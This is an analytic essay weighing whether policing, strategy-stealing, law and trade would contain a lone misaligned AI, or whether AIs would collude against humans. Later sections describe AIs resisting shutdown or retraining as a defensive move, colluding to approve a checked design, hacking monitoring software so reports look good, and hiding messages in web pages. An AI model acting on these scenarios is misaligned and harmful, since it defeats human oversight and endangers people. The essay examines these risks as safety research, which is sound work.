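2. Let each group, with the help of aligned AI, pursue influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does.
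3. There are now 100 equal players, and nothing favours any of them, so each can expect about 1% of the influence over the future.
4. The 99 human groups together can therefore expect about 99%.

This division of the world into groups is hypothetical. It only shows what the majority could get without acting together, and the majority might do better by cooperating.

The reasoning comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. If one of 100 players is an unaligned AI, the other 99 can copy its strategy, with each making its own random choices if the strategy involves any. By symmetry, all 100 then expect the same share, which must be 1% because the shares add up to 1. Taylor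 proved more generally that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players has a strategy that earns it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation. The result holds whatever unknown facts affect the game, because a fact that favors the AI's strategy favors the copies equally.

A majority can sometimes do far better than its size suggests. In another of Taylor's games, players each name a number, and those who named the most popular one split everything. With 1,000 numbers to choose from, a majority that secretly agrees on one at random takes almost the whole prize, since an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. A majority can also do worse when it does not divide evenly into groups as large as the minority. Suppose five players have a dollar each and choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group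 splits. If two players choose different colours, the other three start with 60% of the money and end with at most 50%, whatever they choose. With 99% against 1%, the majority divides exactly into 99 groups of the minority's size, so this problem does not arise.

Taylor noted limits to the theorem. The majority has to know something about the minority's strategy to copy it, and in the real world a good move depends on the player's situation. For example, buying the land next to one's own factory doesn't help a group that has no factory. A group would instead have to copy the AI's way of turning its situation into a plan, and Taylor did not think it was obvious how to extract that from another agent's behaviour.

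### What "stealing" a strategy means

To apply the theorem to the real world, Christiano needs the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, humans with about the same resources have an equivalent plan that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money, computers and energy. Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips can start planning for them at once.

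The assumption is most plausible for plans that consist of gathering resources. Christiano writes that an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one, except that the money goes into a different account. The assumption is less plausible for a struggle inside an institution, such as a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. A group can work exclusively with allies who share its values only if those values are common enough, which favours the majority.

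The name "strategy-stealing" misleads many people into thinking that defenders wait to see what the rogue system does and then copy it. That would work badly against a system whose first move kills most of the defenders. The confusion is common enough that one post, *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), is devoted to the different uses of the term.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of two-player games in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be going second, and follow that strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't involve watching an opponent or copying moves, and it doesn't help find good moves. In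 *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) showed that even when such a proof guarantees that the first player can win, finding the winning move can be a problem for which computer scientists expect no fast method exists.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, worried that an aligned AI might be unable to observe or understand its opponent's plan. Christiano replied that he pictured the aligned AI finding the plan itself, with whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used, rather than observing it. For example, if a rogue system could work out that a certain virus would be devastating, aligned systems of equal ability could have worked it out at the same time and started on a vaccine. The assumption therefore depends on the aligned systems planning about as well as the rogue one, and on there being something useful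 for them to do with the same knowledge.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI but cannot align it, building it is an excellent strategy for anyone who shares its goals and useless to everyone else. This failure is still possible when only one system among many is thought to be misaligned, because the systems may share a flaw. Misaligned systems might then control the 99% of resources as well.

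Several other items on the list arise because some aims are easier to pursue than others. People may be easier to persuade of a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than of a subtle set of values. Institutions that chase measurable short-term targets may outgrow those that pursue something harder to measure. AIs with simple, explicit aims might merge by agreeing on a compromise between them, while humans struggle to agree on how to govern a joint venture. Humans also want to use some of their resources now. If unaligned AI devotes all its resources to influencing the future and humans devote a tenth of theirs, Christiano estimates that an AI with 1% of the resources could gain about 10% of the influence over the future. He expects people to find workable remedies for some of these problems, such as taxing savers or holding lotteries that concentrate influence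 in a few hands.

Threats and recklessness are harder for the majority to copy. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot make the same threat, because it would lose far more by carrying it out. Christiano says he has no strong view on how serious this is, but could imagine it being a big deal. He worries less about agents who take risky shortcuts because they do not mind if the world ends. Causing extinction deliberately seems much easier to him than causing it by accident, though he adds that this depends on present technology and could change.

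Aligned AI is also at a disadvantage because human bodies and minds are vulnerable. It has to keep people alive, partly because it needs them to tell it what they want, so an AI that cares only about paperclips can gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague. The rogue AI might instead be the more vulnerable side, since it relies on power stations and chip factories that people can switch off. Minds are easier to attack than bodies. If an aligned system takes its aims from whatever its owner wants, an attacker only has to change what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but Christiano doubts that they would accept such isolation.

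Time can also put humans at a disadvantage. A sixteenth-century noble with very particular wishes for the future had no good way to impose them on his descendants, whereas an AI may be able to keep its aims fixed. Christiano is about ten times less worried by this drift between generations than by other changes in values, because he is inclined to let later generations make their own choices. Dai raised a separate worry that some decisions may have to be made before people have used much computation, however many years that takes. If so, a plan to gather influence first and think about its use later would lose something that no amount of influence could recover.

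The list does not include secrecy as a separate item, although Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof still holds, because the 99 groups do not need to share a secret, and each keeps only its own, as the AI does.

### War, hiding and obedience

Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act as if it were. Most readers who answered a poll on his essay's page doubted that it is close enough. Of the 23 who gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation, four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, gave 20%. These readers were self-selected, but they had good reasons for their doubts.

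Critics' main objection is that the contest is not unit-sum. War can destroy influence over the future, so 99% of what remains may be very little. The damage may also be uneven, because pandemics and famines harm people but not software. Suppose each attack by an unaligned AI destroys 90% of what humans hold and 10% of what the AI holds. One attack raises the AI's share from 1% to about 8%, a second to 45% and a third to 88%. The AI has lost 27% of its original holdings but dominates what is left. Humans would not benefit from copying the strategy, because they would be releasing plagues on themselves. These figures are invented and do not measure whether attack is easier than defence, but they show how far a minority can rise without using its resources more productively than anyone else.

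Christiano answers that a large majority need not rely on matching its opponent's strategy, since it "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". It is reasonable to expect this of a majority, but stopping an opponent requires knowing that it exists, and the argument was attractive mainly because nobody had to find the rogue system. A hidden system can study the other 99%, who live in known cities and run known data centres, and choose when to attack. The 99% could prepare in ways that work against any attacker, such as stockpiling vaccines and securing software, and they might discover the same weapons in advance, but they could not strike a system that nobody has noticed.

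Christiano wants AI that stays under its user's control and acts on the user's near-term wishes. Dai's deepest objection, in the comments on the essay, was that such an AI would go along with its user's mistakes, while a rogue one would plan far ahead with superhuman skill. He compared the user to somebody playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that the opponent is taking the better squares, but can't stop it without handing every move to an AI of their own. Krueger raised a similar problem for defenders who insist on simple, predictable orders.

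Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, the user would tell it to make money and make sure that the user stayed in control of the company and its profits. A user who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to collect those instead. This works if people can trust the result of such broad delegation, which alignment is supposed to make possible. Dai had suggested earlier that the assumption was more a goal to work towards than something to take for granted. Christiano agreed that the research goal of making it true deserved its own, better name.

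### Values that lose even when alignment works

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked what remains of the problem once alignment is solved. He assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI. Human values might still compete, because AI could supply the labour while people supply the values, just as a security guard does the work of protecting a child whose parent hired him. The hard question for Carlsmith is whether some values would lose even if everyone could use equally capable AI to pursue whatever they cared about.

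Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from ordinary wasteful competition. In an arms race both sides would rather spend less, so an agreement that both could trust would leave everybody better off. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements possible. A failure of strategy-stealing is worse because the other side likes the result. His main example is a value system that he compares to locusts, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted paperclips would never do this, since it needs the matter, and it would gladly agree to a slower race, but the locusts have no reason to.

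Carlsmith also worries about less exotic disadvantages. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, and they have frail humans to protect. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents would count as a loss but their rivals would not. Agents who never stop to reflect may move faster than those who do, even if their haste is a mistake by their own standards. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably need firm limits on some kinds of competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. This also frightens him, because a power strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian or halt growth and learning.

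An audience member asked whether the failures might hurt bad values as easily as good ones. Carlsmith admitted that he was cheating a little by picking the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, since the process that produces real rivals might never produce that one. The danger also depends on the physics of space warfare. A commenter on the talk thinks it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage, which would let a group that already held a galaxy keep it. The commenter therefore estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith is puzzled that people are so confident about space warfare.

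He sets aside the next hundred years to focus on the very long run, so little of his argument applies to a rogue system on the internet. Moral constraints and human physical vulnerability would also matter in that conflict. A defending system that must avoid civilian deaths, obey the law and wait for human approval has fewer options than an equally intelligent attacker without those requirements.

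### How much of the argument survives

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in his summary of Christiano's essay that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. He was puzzled about how this situation would arise, because in the futures he usually worried about, alignment fails and unaligned AI ends up with most of the resources. He suggested that the 99% case, which is the case of one misaligned system among many, could arise if people had mostly solved alignment but still built an unaligned AI by accident, or if somebody malicious built one on purpose.

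In that case the argument can absorb a good deal of failure, provided that the failure gives the rogue side a one-time advantage. Suppose that every unit of the rogue system's resources earns m times as much influence as a unit of its opponents'. Starting from 1%, its share becomes

m / (m + 99)

A rogue system that starts with 1% of the resources gets about 9% if it has an advantage of 10 to 1, and it would need 99 to 1 to reach half. A rogue copy that starts with one part in 100,000 would need an advantage of nearly 100,000 to 1 to reach half.

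Faster growth, unlike a one-time advantage, compounds. If the rogue side doubled its resources every year while everyone else's grew by half, it would go from 1% to parity in about 16 years, and from 0.001% in about 40. Christiano relies on this distinction when he argues that caring more about the long term gives unaligned AI a one-time advantage and leaves the basic contest unchanged. Somebody would presumably notice a system growing that fast and try to stop it, but then the defenders would be relying on policing rather than on matching its strategy.

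The other weak point is that Taylor's theorem concerns expected shares. An expected share of 1% could mean that the rogue system ends up with 1% of the world's influence, which humanity could live with. It could also mean a 1% chance of taking everything. A fair lottery for the whole world among the 100 players would satisfy every condition of the theorem, and if ten of those players were rogue, the chance that a rogue system won would be 10%. Christiano's argument therefore limits how much a small rogue system can expect to gain, but it limits the risk of catastrophe only if influence is divided among many holders and no single event can settle the contest.

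Where those conditions hold, the argument is a good reply to the worry that a hidden copy could quietly accumulate money and machines until it overtakes everyone else. The copy would have to outgrow 99 groups that could do all the same things, with better access to computers and no need to hide. The argument does not apply to a dominant first mover, because its lead means that its rivals cannot find equally good strategies. It also does not apply to a single irreversible attack, for which a system needs only enough resources to carry it out, even if it could have won little influence by competing.

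## The case that policing, deterrence and law would contain a rogue system

Dangerous people mostly fail or hold back because police catch enough criminals and armies make attacking risky enough. On one view, a rogue AI would be another dangerous actor, and the same methods would contain it. Unlike Christiano's argument about resources, this one depends on someone finding the rogue system if it doesn't already have good enough reasons not to attack. In this section, "system" means whatever acts on one set of aims, whether one copy or a model with all its copies.

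### Outmatched rather than absent

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares such a system to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably has chemical and biological weapons too. A state with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power.

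Barak measures intelligence very roughly in units of computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. The world stays orderly now because spending on defence and policing far exceeds what criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attack. AI makes each unit of spending more effective for both sides, so the balance should hold as long as the defenders have far more intelligence than the attackers. The margin the defenders need may grow, because AI might help attackers more. Barak answers that it cannot help them infinitely more, and that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, though critics have disputed how far this protects the defenders.

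The comparison works only if the misaligned side is small. The United States can dominate North Korea but not Russia, which could destroy it, and peace with Russia depends on each side fearing the other. If misaligned systems had a third of the world's computing power, the situation would be more like the one with Russia. Barak adds that people would need ways to make sure that the other systems are working towards the goals they were given. Flaws that several models share would therefore weaken his argument more than the strength of any one rogue system would.

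Even in the North Korean example, containment depends on more than superior resources. The country has built nuclear weapons despite being outmatched, and it could kill millions of people with them. Its neighbours are safe largely because its leaders want to stay alive and in power, and would lose both if they attacked. Deterrence works only on an opponent that has something to lose and expects to lose it by attacking. An AI that wanted to keep running and gathering resources might be deterred. A copy that expected its owner to delete it next week would have little to lose, and so would a system whose only aim was to release a virus.

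Barak gives one reason to think greater intelligence would make deterrence work better. Many large attacks, including Pearl Harbor, did not advance the attackers' own aims, and he thinks better calculation would have prevented them. By that reasoning, a very capable rogue system would be less likely than a human fanatic to start a war it was bound to lose, though it would also be better at spotting a war it could win.

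### Alarms and locks

If some misaligned systems will always exist, people need to notice when one starts to act. Barak thinks detection matters more than prevention, and he quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. His argument is about people who misuse AI. Somebody determined to make a biological weapon will not give up because a model refuses to help, and refusals also block other people who ask the same question, most of whom may have good reasons. Monitoring is harder to get past, because an attacker has to go unnoticed with every question, whereas one answer is enough to defeat refusals.

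The same reasoning applies to a rogue system if its plan takes many steps. Suppose monitors have an independent 5% chance of noticing each visible step. A plan with 50 visible steps would go unnoticed only 8% of the time, so even weak monitoring works well against a long plan. If only five steps were visible, the plan would go unnoticed 77% of the time.

Detection depends on visible acts, and a misaligned system may not need many to cause a catastrophe. It might design a weapon on computers that nobody watches, or as part of a research job that looks legitimate. People also have to respond in time, but the officials in Krueger's exercise took months to unplug the servers after everyone had noticed the rogue AI.

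Barak expects that a lot of monitoring will be necessary. He suggests that safety might require using more computing power to check a model's work than to do it, and that developers should always reserve a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power for safety. He also acknowledges the risk to privacy, since the same tools would help a government watch its citizens.

If aligned systems dominate, he expects them to discover any dangerous new technology before the misaligned ones do, giving people time to prepare. He also thinks the Covid-19 pandemic showed that governments can act quickly and impose harsh restrictions. But those restrictions came after the virus had spread to many countries, and they did not stop it. Early discovery helps only if it leads to a defence, and for an engineered pandemic this might mean making and distributing a vaccine before anyone knows of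 an attack.

### Good AI against bad AI

A blunter version of the argument is that if everybody has powerful AI, the good AIs will beat the bad ones because they have more resources behind them. People often credit this claim to Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio, who has debated LeCun many times, answers it in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, but attributes it only to "some" people, who reason that there are more good people than bad.

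Bengio first objects that an AI may behave badly even if its owner means well. This objection concerns how many AIs would be misaligned, so someone who already assumes that most are aligned can set it aside. His next objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a rogue AI can choose a form of attack that strongly favors the attacker, so being outnumbered may not matter much. His main example is a biological weapon, which an AI could develop secretly and release all at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people die.

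He then explains why the human record may be a poor guide. Armies seldom use biological weapons, mainly because the disease might spread to their own side, and even an army with a cure could not be sure it would still work after the pathogen mutated. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have this problem. People refrain from harming each other partly because they are vulnerable to the same dangers, and better policing could not replace that restraint.

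A rogue AI that wanted to keep running would still have a reason not to kill people if it needed them to work in power stations and chip factories. Bengio notes that this reason would disappear once AI systems could do physical work by controlling robots. He thinks defenders should try to find countermeasures, but says nobody can be at all sure they would find them in time. His objections do not show that a rogue AI would win, but because human extinction is at stake, he expects very strong evidence from anyone who says there is no need to worry.

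LeCun made other arguments in the autumn of 2026. In September he told an audience in Paris that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). An interview by Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun blamed the people who had failed to isolate the agents properly and said the agents did what their designers had built them to do.

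That explanation may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because people will make mistakes when they isolate future systems too. A careless engineer could let out a dangerous system as easily as a harmless one.

LeCun's remarks in Seoul on 12 October are closer to the question of one system among many. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI develops gradually and across many fields, so an AI with superpowers could not suddenly appear and dominate humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that one system will get far ahead of all the others, but it does not rebut Bengio's example of the biological weapon.

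### Why a system that cannot win might keep the law

A misaligned system might not need to be stopped, because it might have good reason to obey the law. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that such a system would usually do better by working within the law than by attempting a takeover. If a takeover failed, the system would lose whatever it had. A very capable system could instead sell its work and become far richer than any human.

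Barnett thinks human weakness makes peace more likely. If people become slow and unskilled compared with AIs, the AIs could easily beat them in a fight but would have little reason to start one. Barnett points out that Jeff Bezos could overpower a minimum-wage worker but has no reason to rob one.

Law would also protect AIs from each other. An AI that helped to take people's property would weaken the rules that protect its own, which it would need when newer models made it obsolete too. Barnett compares this to how societies treat people over 80. The young could seize their savings, but then everyone would wonder who was next. He expects people to live on capital and arrangements like pensions after their work has lost its value.

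The main reply is that a misaligned system could obey the law while it was weak, collect money and trust, and break the law once nobody could punish it. Its good behaviour would then be little evidence of what it would do later. Barnett accepts that his argument fails for an AI that is vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including the other AIs. Bengio sets the limit lower, writing that deals work only when neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty.

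The objection that a misaligned system could wait until it is strong enough to defy the law is weaker when only one system is misaligned. That system would have to overpower the other AI systems as well as humans, and it may never be able to if they improve as fast as it does. The danger is greater if many systems are misaligned, because they might uphold the law among themselves but not extend its protection to people.

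An AI could also obey the law and still behave badly. Bengio compares a very capable AI to a company whose lawyers look for a way to make money within the letter of the law. The AI will reach a goal safely when that is easy, but otherwise it will search for an interpretation of its instructions that allows what people meant to forbid. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but they might not get many chances to do so with a superhuman AI.

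Barnett's peaceful outcome may not be good. If AIs lawfully came to own nearly everything, humans could all be rich by today's standards and still have permanently lost control of their future.

### Trade as a way out of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the incentive argument as a game. They consider moderately powerful AIs, which could seriously damage humanity but would take a real risk by attacking it. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as a human attack.

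| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

The numbers only indicate an order of preference. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

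Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes both sides into this game. An AI is its owner's property. A company would rather have a model that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it will replace the second, and the police and courts will support its right to do so. The AI can expect this, so it has a reason to resist. The company benefits from the shutdown, while any retaliation might harm everyone.

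The threat of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask what the law could give such an AI that it would not want to lose.

The first proposal is to give the AI a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AI work for them, with a payoff of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI would obey, because a war would give it only 1,000. But this result depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. The right would also be hard to believe in, because humans would give something up by granting it and could take it back later.

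Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In the goods game that Salib and Goldstein use, a buyer and a seller get 1 each if there is no deal and 3 each if both keep their word. Without a court, each does better by cheating, so they make no deal. With a court that makes cheaters pay, both do better by keeping their word. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need the right to own property, or somebody could take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it.

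An attack is worth 5,000 and a deal only 3, but an attack happens once and deals can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than 5,000, so peace is worth more than conquest. A signed promise not to attack would not be enough, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

There is some evidence from human societies that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, these groups could not easily have destroyed each other and taken everything, and an AI might be able to do this to humans.

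The result is less secure than the figure of 1,667 deals implies. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed. With their numbers, it could also mean that no number of deals would be enough. If there is a chance r in each round that the relationship ends, the expected total from trade is 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. An AI would therefore have to expect more than 1,667 further deals on average. At one deal a day, that would take more than four and a half years, which is a long time for an AI model to remain in use, though larger deals would shorten it.

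Peace also depends on trust. Once trade is worth more than 5,000, each side does best to cooperate if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. The more trade is worth, the more distrust peace can survive. If trade were worth 6,000 to the AI, it would do better to cooperate as long as it thought the chance of a human attack was below 50%. At 5,100, that chance would have to be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights while AIs are still weak, because humans would be giving up something they could have taken by force, which would make their intentions easier to believe.

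The scheme depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs were better than humans at everything. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If a shortage of chips limits its progress, it would rather pay humans to look after its servers than use computing time to control robots. But if it is short of energy, humans are competing with it for what it needs most, and its best move is to take the power stations and let people starve.

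An AI could also use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Because a breach might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much closer it brought the AI to being impossible to govern. They admit that "we are dead either way" if an AI can already defeat humans with little loss to itself, whether or not it has rights.

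Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as one player, which makes it a poor fit for a world in which most systems are aligned. The aligned systems would side with humans, so the misaligned one would have worse odds and more reason to make a deal. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth 40% of the original resources to each. If a lone rogue system had only a 1% chance, war would be worth 0.8% to it, and a very small share of the world's resources would be enough to make peace the better option.

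The argument is also harder to rely on when there are many systems, because it has to work for every misaligned one. Ninety-nine of them might accept such a deal while another, which had no use for money or computing time, released a virus. That system would not fear losing contracts or property, so the defenders would have to find it before it acted.

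## The case that AI systems would side with each other against humans

Barak and Barnett assume that other AI systems would fight a rogue system or at least uphold the law. But those systems might prefer to make a deal with it. *The polarity problem draft* suggests that people are likely to be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. Yudkowsky and others reply that the AIs could keep a stable balance of power among themselves while humans lost everything. In this section, "system" means a model with all its copies, unless the argument is about single copies.

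### A balance of power that leaves humans out

Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a future in which strong AI is widely available and a balance of power keeps the law working. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligent systems could make reliable agreements with each other, or build new systems they all trusted, and would therefore form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals".

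D'Angelo pointed out that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more than with the citizens they represent, yet the courts mostly work. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said they would not want to. Yudkowsky agreed that many lawyers would not, but said that building even one AI that would not want to exterminate people is the alignment problem. Without such an AI, he said, a coalition of AIs would have no reason to protect people.

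Yudkowsky was describing a world in which developers have aligned none of the AIs. For that world, his argument is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that variety alone will keep people safe. But if most systems are aligned, they are like D'Angelo's lawyers, who could join a plot but don't want to.

The two also disagreed about whether a coalition would kill people. Yudkowsky thought it might, to stop them from building rival superintelligences. D'Angelo thought stopping them without killing them would be much easier. Even a ban would be a catastrophe, because a coalition that could enforce it forever would already control humanity's future.

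Yudkowsky makes the same claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different aims, plus humanity, and expects the 20 to cooperate and leave humanity out. He argues that humans could not join, partly because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. Barnett expects AIs to respect what humans own, because theft would weaken the rules that protect the AIs' own property. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who see a farmer take eggs from his hens don't conclude that he also steals from his neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They argue that nobody could predict when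 the humans would revolt, but that the humans would surely end up in charge. The colonisation of Africa is a closer parallel. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the continent among themselves fairly peacefully, and their agreements with each other did not protect the people who lived there.

Barnett's point about obsolescence still has some force, because any AI may one day become obsolete and need rules that protect the weak, whereas a farmer never turns into a hen. The AIs could try to write rules that protected only older AIs, but they would need a way to enforce them.

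### How AIs could make deals that humans cannot

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things that the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to get its managers to serve the owners' interests over their own. Dai suggests that AIs might find merging much more attractive, since they could create a third AI to act for both that need not have any interests of its own.

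Suppose that one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. If war is worth 40% of all resources to each of them, as in Salib and Goldstein's example, both would do better by building a joint successor that valued the two products equally and spent 50% of all resources on each. They would not need to trust each other much if they built the successor where both could watch and handed over their resources gradually.

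AIs might also cooperate by reading each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each AI could choose to cooperate only if the other's code would make it cooperate in return. Neither would then gain by cheating, because the other would detect the plan and refuse to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs could redesign themselves to make such checks easier.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives an example of how two AIs with different goals could collude against a developer who uses one to check the other. One AI designs a molecular-scale machine and has a hidden goal of making staples. The other checks the design and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal. It commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker that can verify this commitment has a good reason to approve. In a simpler version, the designer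 hides code in the design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would notice this offer even though a human reviewer would miss it.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so efforts to preserve human law would probably be futile. He was answering Hanson, who had compared humanity's future among far more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who obey the law, and Hanson hoped that robots would use the same law with humans as with each other.

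Dai also noticed a disadvantage for aligned systems. Developers may want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it. A corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that was not corrigible or that answered to different people. A lone rogue system would therefore have trouble recruiting corrigible systems. But defending systems that belong to rival companies or states might also be unable to combine as closely as misaligned ones could.

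### Why paying informers might not work

Developers could reward AIs for reporting each other's plots. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a city of sociopaths with a few children nominally in charge. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure. The system fails once the sociopaths can take the chest.

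Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to face the most pressure to collude when they are about to finish aligning a superintelligence for their human employers. Misaligned AIs would lose their last chance at the resources of the universe once that superintelligence existed, so they would search especially hard for a way to cooperate before then.

This comparison assumes that everyone in the city except the children is a sociopath. A few honest residents could warn the children if they learned of the plot and could prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that adding more AIs is unlikely to help someone who cannot get even one to do good work. That is a fair point about a developer who cannot align any AI, but it does not settle what would happen if most of the AIs were honest.

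### Many systems with the same motive

AI systems might hardly need to bargain with each other if training had given them all the same motive. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, describes such a case in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He supposes that developers train many systems in a way that leaves them all wanting to take over if they get the chance, perhaps to set their own rewards. Many safety schemes rely on one AI to police the others, but if all the systems want a takeover and act at the same time, none will stop the rest.

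Shulman's scenario starts with hacking, because the tools for monitoring, retraining and restricting AIs are all software. The AIs find security holes in the computers that run these tools, or plant holes while writing code for their employers. From then on the monitoring reports look good, so people go on building data centres, robots and automated weapons. Humans may discover the deception only when their army disobeys an order. To coordinate, the AIs could use encrypted messages, or hide references in web pages and scientific papers that only another AI would understand.

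People might join the coalition too. Shulman suggests that the AIs could offer advanced technology to countries that were falling behind, in return for server farms and workers. He compares them to the conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire with forces made up mostly of local allies and later subjugated those allies as well.

If each system wants a high reward only for itself, the systems could in principle fight over who sets the rewards. But a reward is only a number in a computer, so a coalition could presumably give every member as much as it wanted using few resources. A greater weakness of the scenario is that Shulman assumes people have lost control of every AI in the world. The scenario describes what would happen if all the defending systems had the same flaw, but includes no estimate of how likely that is.

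The blogger Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out how big such a group could be in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first AI able to do a person's intellectual work would appear around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for

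10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky took his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose central estimate for running a copy is ten times higher. With that figure and the same training cost, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes, however, that her central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his own.

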